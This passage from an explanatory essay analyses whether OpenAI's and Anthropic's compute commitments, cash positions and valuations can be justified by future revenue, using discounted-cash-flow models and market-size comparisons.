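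Open-weight models add to the pressure. Anyone can download and run them, so many companies can offer the same model and compete on price. These companies have to cover inference costs, but they didn't have to pay for training. Once an open-weight model can do a task well enough, its hosting price roughly limits what a lab can charge for that task. Sacra cites Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026 and the American company Fireworks hosts in the United States. The coding company Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier version of Kimi. Each task Composer 2.5 can handle reduces the number of tokens Cursor buys from the large labs.

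Rival labs can also cut prices. Google designs its own chips and runs its models in its own data centers, which may let it serve customers more cheaply than labs that rent their machines. OpenAI made what Dina calls "aggressive price cuts" in 2026. The cuts, new models and better agents seem to have helped its revenue recover, but its loss still grew.

Sevilla and colleagues give several reasons why competition might not remove all the profit. Industries with only a few suppliers often have high margins because customers have limited alternatives. Labs can specialize, as Anthropic did with coding, and one might discover a technique the others cannot copy. Customers would also find it harder to switch away from a model that keeps learning from their work. The argument about having few suppliers is weaker wherever an open-weight model is good enough, because then there are many suppliers.

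Gross margins have moved in both directions so far. OpenAI's fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to reports cited by Sevilla and colleagues, even though inference at a given level of quality became much cheaper. Anthropic expected a margin of about 40 percent at the end of 2025. By mid-2026 it was telling investors that its margin was roughly 50 percent and would reach 77 percent by 2028, according to Futurum Group. The same projections put revenue at $70 billion in 2028, a yearly rate that Anthropic had nearly reached by the third quarter of 2026, so the revenue projection was far too low. The margin projection could still be too high, since customers who buy much more usually ask for lower prices, and Anthropic's contractual discounts suggest that some already have.

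## How much revenue the spending requires

Premise 5 is that the labs' spending can pay off only with very large revenue. "Pay off" can mean that a lab covers the bills it has agreed to pay, or that it also earns enough for its shareholders to get their money back with a return. The second takes far more revenue, so a lab could pay every bill and still be a bad investment.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

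Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, in its amended prospectus of November 2. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027, another $381 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

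Earlier reports gave lower totals because they counted different contracts. The first figure, $518 billion, came from a confidential draft that Reuters saw and covered six partners over a decade (KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). The public version of October 26 described the main contracts but left the total blank, so readers calculated their own. Tully added up seven contracts for computing services and equipment and got $630 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

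The November totals also include deals signed after September, but they exclude an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for additional Google chips between 2028 and 2031, because that amount depends on delivery and price.

Anthropic owes only part of this regardless of use. The firmest part is $276.2 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, or about $34 billion a year according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic uses less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The contracts with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, are worth up to $120.5 billion, but *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that from early 2027 either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

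*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classifies $213.8 billion of the commitments as conditional or terminable, for example because a supplier still has to find financing. Subtracting that from $895.4 billion leaves about $680 billion. Tully, counting more narrowly, finds $441 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel. The amount it must pay whatever happens is probably between these two figures.

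Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June they were under contract to buy only about $10.8 billion more, according to Kahn. That is less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes for computing and other commitments in the coming year.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion. Its costs other than computing, excluding stock-based pay and the matched donations, were about $18 billion a year. The commitments that fall due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average $117 billion a year. To cover both, Anthropic needs about $136 billion a year, twice its third-quarter rate. Investors have heard a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to a Reuters report that Peterson cites, which would be more than enough.

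If revenue instead stopped growing now, Anthropic would be short by about $21 billion in the first year and $68 billion in each year after that, or about $240 billion by the end of 2030. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public. This money would last until some time in 2030, and Anthropic could make it last longer by ending the SpaceXAI contracts. So Anthropic can survive several years of disappointing sales, but it can't meet its commitments without substantial growth.

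Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which by his estimate leaves about a one-in-ten chance that sales will be worse. Buying too little computing is also risky, because customers who cannot get enough may go to a competitor.

Some of the suppliers have agreed to provide more money if Anthropic needs it, up to $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. But Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets, as Zinner points out, so this money would be hardest to get if sales fell short.

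### OpenAI's larger gap

OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic and has to pay sooner. It has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Spread evenly through 2030, that is roughly $180 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November. Public reports do not show how much of the commitment OpenAI could cancel.

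OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). At this year's pace, the money would last almost three years, but OpenAI expects to keep losing cash for longer. In September the Financial Times reported that the company projected a $278 billion cash deficit for 2026 through 2030. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves $233 billion, so OpenAI would have to raise more than $100 billion even if everything went to plan.

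Under the same plan, revenue would reach $350 billion in 2030. Peterson offers a rough comparison with OpenAI's computing capacity. In 2025 OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $20 billion from 1.9 gigawatts. Known data-center projects would bring its capacity to about 9.6 gigawatts by the end of 2028, enough to support $100 billion at the same revenue per gigawatt. To earn $350 billion two years later, OpenAI would need much more capacity or much more revenue per gigawatt.

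### Peterson's calculation

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its March funding round and Anthropic at $965 billion in its May round. In the main calculation, Peterson asks how much revenue each company would need in ten years for its future cash to be worth that much today. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, a dollar received ten years from now is worth 25 cents today.

The equation is

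λP = Σ [R₀ × (R_T/R₀)^(t/T) × m_t / (1 + r)^t] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T],

where Σ adds up the years from t = 1 to t = T, and the margin in each year is m_t = m₀ + (m_T − m₀) × t/T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price investors put on the whole company | $852 billion for OpenAI, $965 billion for Anthropic |
| λ | Share of that price the business has to justify | 1 |
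| R₀ | Yearly revenue at the start | $24 billion for OpenAI, $47 billion for Anthropic |
| R_T | Yearly revenue in the last year | The unknown to solve for |
| T | Number of years | 10 |
| m_t | Cash margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment | Rises evenly from m₀ = −10% to m_T = 25% |
| r | Discount rate | 15% |
| g | Yearly growth after year ten, forever | 2% |
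| q | Share of the value after year ten that counts | 1 |

The first part of the equation adds up the cash from the first ten years, and the second values all the cash after that. Solving it for OpenAI gives revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, which produces $330 billion of cash at a 25 percent margin. If that cash then grows by 2 percent a year forever, it is worth $2.59 trillion in year ten ($330 billion × 1.02 / 0.13) and $640 billion today, which is three quarters of the $852 billion price. The share is almost the same for Anthropic. Most of what investors paid for is therefore cash that the companies would earn after 2036.

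| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 15% discount rate, 25% margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, 25% margin | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 15% discount rate, 40% margin | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, 40% margin | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |
| Reference, but only half the value after year ten counts | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion | $4.56 trillion |

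In the reference case, revenue has to grow by 49 percent a year at OpenAI and 41 percent at Anthropic for ten years. In the most favorable case, the required rates are 31 percent for OpenAI and 23 percent for Anthropic.

The reference answer is nearly four times the most favorable one because three differences multiply. A 40 percent margin yields 1.6 times as much cash from each dollar of year-ten revenue as a 25 percent margin. A stream of cash that grows forever is worth about 1.6 times as much in year ten at a 10 percent discount rate as at 15 percent. The lower rate also makes that year-ten sum worth about 1.6 times as much today. The three factors multiply to roughly four.

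A margin of 40 percent would be very high. Peterson gives two comparisons, measured a little differently. ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, kept 34.5 percent of its 2025 revenue as cash after buying equipment, or about 20 percent after subtracting pay in shares. Accenture, a consulting company, kept 15.6 percent. The reference case uses 25 percent, which is between the 15.6 and 34.5 percent figures and is optimistic for a business that has to keep buying computing. But its 15 percent discount rate is high for a company that survives and matures, since investors usually accept lower returns from large, established businesses. The most plausible answer may therefore be in the middle, perhaps near $1.21 trillion, which assumes a 10 percent discount rate and a 25 percent margin.

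But valuations have since risen. OpenAI is now trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), and by December 4 its shares were 45 percent above the offering price, which makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion. Peterson also tried valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which add up to almost the same total as the current ones. At those valuations, the required revenue rises to $5.37 trillion in the reference case and $1.41 trillion in the most favorable one. Doubling the starting revenue lowers the reference figures by only 2 to 3 percent.

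### Where that much money could come from

OpenAI's revenue run rate is $50 billion, and Anthropic's, by an outside estimate for the end of October, is about $80 billion. Together they come to about $130 billion. The $733 billion is between five and six times that total, and the $2.79 trillion is about 21 times.

Peterson compares the requirements with three invented figures for what the world might spend on AI software and services in 2036, including work that AI companies do for customers.

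| World spending on AI in 2036 | Share needed for $733 billion | Share needed for $2.79 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 37% | 140% |
| $5 trillion | 15% | 56% |
| $10 trillion | 7% | 28% |

The reference case is impossible in a $2 trillion market because the two labs would need more than 100 percent of it. At the higher valuations, the same is true of a $5 trillion market. The smaller shares are not easy to reach either, because the labs have to divide the market with Google, open-weight models and companies that build products on top of the models. All three markets are also far larger than Menlo's figure of $177 billion for current business spending.

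Subscriptions would cover only a small part of the required revenue. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscribers and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI about $53 billion a year. Most of the rest, between $295 billion and $1.27 trillion, would have to come from usage charges, mostly for work done by agents.

Current pay for such work gives a sense of how much that is. Figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that in 2023 about 50 million Americans worked in management, business, finance, computing, engineering, science, law, media and office support, and earned roughly $4.5 trillion. If worldwide pay for such work is three times that, which is a guess, and grows by 4 percent a year, it will reach around $22 trillion in 2036. The $733 billion would be about 3 percent of that total, and the $2.79 trillion about 12 percent. At the higher valuations, the range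 is 6 to 24 percent. By contrast, pay for all of the world's mathematical research is about $5.3 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the $733 billion.

AI would have to do more work than these percentages suggest, because nobody will pay a lab as much for the work as they pay a worker. If customers pay the labs 25 cents for every dollar of work that AI takes over, revenue of $733 billion requires AI to do 13 percent of the world's knowledge work, measured by pay. Revenue of $2.79 trillion requires it to do half, and $5.37 trillion nearly all. The labs could reach these revenues with a smaller share if AI also does useful work that nobody is paid to do today, which probably includes some of the new software that companies are writing.

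So at current share prices, premise 5 is true even on the most favorable assumptions. Investors need AI to become a large part of how the world does office work, and OpenAI and Anthropic to collect much of the money. That is very demanding, but 3 or 6 percent of pay is not an absurd amount to spend on a technology that can already do many of the tasks.

### Earlier estimates of the gap

In June 2024, David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital estimated in *AI's $600B Question* how much revenue was needed to justify spending on AI data centers. He started with Nvidia's expected chip sales of $150 billion a year. He doubled that figure because chips make up about half the cost of a data center, then doubled it again so that the companies using the data centers could earn a 50 percent margin. The required revenue came to $600 billion, which was $500 billion more than technology companies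 were earning from AI, even under generous assumptions. OpenAI's revenue was then running at $3.4 billion a year.

AI revenue is now about 15 times as high, but chip sales have grown too. Nvidia sold about $194 billion of data-center products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, so the revenue required under Cahn's formula is now about $775 billion. If Menlo's $177 billion is right, the gap is still around $600 billion, although revenue covers a much larger share of the requirement than in 2024. The formula is crude. For example, it counts chips that Meta uses to choose which advertisements to show, but Menlo's figure excludes Meta's advertising sales.

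In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain & Company estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for enough computing to meet expected demand. It estimated that they would be $800 billion short even if customers spent all their savings from AI on more AI. Getting from $177 billion to $2 trillion in four years would take growth of 83 percent a year. This is possible, since business spending on AI applications roughly quadrupled in the past year, but few markets keep growing so fast once they are this large.

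### Fast growth and a missed target

OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, and the company said its run rate from business customers doubled. But on December 3 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below the company's target. People who spoke to the newspaper said neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected, partly because its newest model, GPT-6.2, disappointed them.

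The target was high. If OpenAI was 20 percent short, it had been aiming for about $62 billion, or growth of a quarter in two months. OpenAI is also still ahead of the revenue path in Peterson's reference case for the March valuation, which starts at $24 billion in March 2026 and does not reach $50 billion until early 2028. Its sales could stay flat for another year and still be on schedule if its run rate is comparable with the earlier figure, but Forlini notes that OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the run rate.

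OpenAI's costs are a bigger problem. Peterson's reference path has OpenAI losing about 6.5 cents of cash per dollar of revenue in the first year. If OpenAI takes in around $35 billion in 2026, as its reported quarterly results suggest, a cash loss of $45 billion would be about $1.30 per dollar. Peterson tested something similar by replacing OpenAI's first five years of cash flow with the projected $278 billion deficit. This raises the required revenue in year ten by about a quarter, from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. That increase matters less than whether OpenAI ever reaches a 25 percent margin, but large early losses also make OpenAI dependent on new investors every year until then.

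Those investors have become harder to find. Since early October OpenAI has lowered both the amount it wants to raise and the valuation, and by December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round. Shares in other AI companies also fell on October 8, after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). On December 4, the day after the Journal's report, Nvidia fell another 8 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12 percent. Forlini also attributes part of that day's fall to a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive.

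Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day. They should have fallen too if investors had concluded that AI in general could not earn enough. Investors seem to doubt OpenAI in particular, along with the companies that sell it chips and computing. This is consistent with customers switching between labs more than giving up on AI, although share prices only show what investors believe.

On the same day as the Journal's report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue". *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the memo. Brockman asked staff to consider how much revenue a project would bring in before starting it, and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. He warned against "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second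 step to turn into revenue". OpenAI will still make some long-term bets, such as drug development, and keep investing in the most advanced reasoning models.

A critic can read the memo as an admission that the company has been pursuing things that do not make money. Weekly users do not produce revenue by themselves, and proofs of famous conjectures are even further from producing it. But Brockman kept the reasoning-model research that produced the proofs, which suggests that OpenAI considers it necessary for future sales. A company about to sell shares to the public also has good reason to emphasize revenue, whether or not it is worried. Still, it is odd for a company to plan six months ahead when three quarters of its valuation depends on cash it would receive more than ten years from now.

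### If AI can improve AI

The labs' most ambitious reply is that these calculations leave out AI that can do AI research. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a business goal. Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach the point where AI is dramatically accelerating its progress, as defined in its safety policy. Rijo notes that this language was new in November. If models soon become far more capable and cheaper to build, projections based on today's sales and costs could be much too low.

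Peterson accepts that this could expand the labs' markets and cut their costs. These changes would raise year-ten revenue and the cash margin in the equation. At a 15 percent discount rate, the two labs together need $1.68 trillion in revenue with a 40 percent margin, compared with $2.79 trillion with a 25 percent margin.

However, rapid progress could also make each lab's position less secure. If a rival can overtake a lab within months, investors should place less value on the cash they expect from it after year ten. If OpenAI's margin rises to 40 percent but its value after year ten is halved, its required revenue is about $1.3 trillion, almost exactly the same as in the reference case. A breakthrough that every leading lab reaches at about the same time might therefore do little for investors, even if it transforms the economy.

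Revenue depends on prices just as much as on usage. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform, whose customers used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June, while the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15 percent. The data cover one platform in one month, and customers may have switched to cheaper models, but they show that usage can grow much faster than revenue. Faster research helps a lab with fixed computing bills mainly if it increases customers' total spending.
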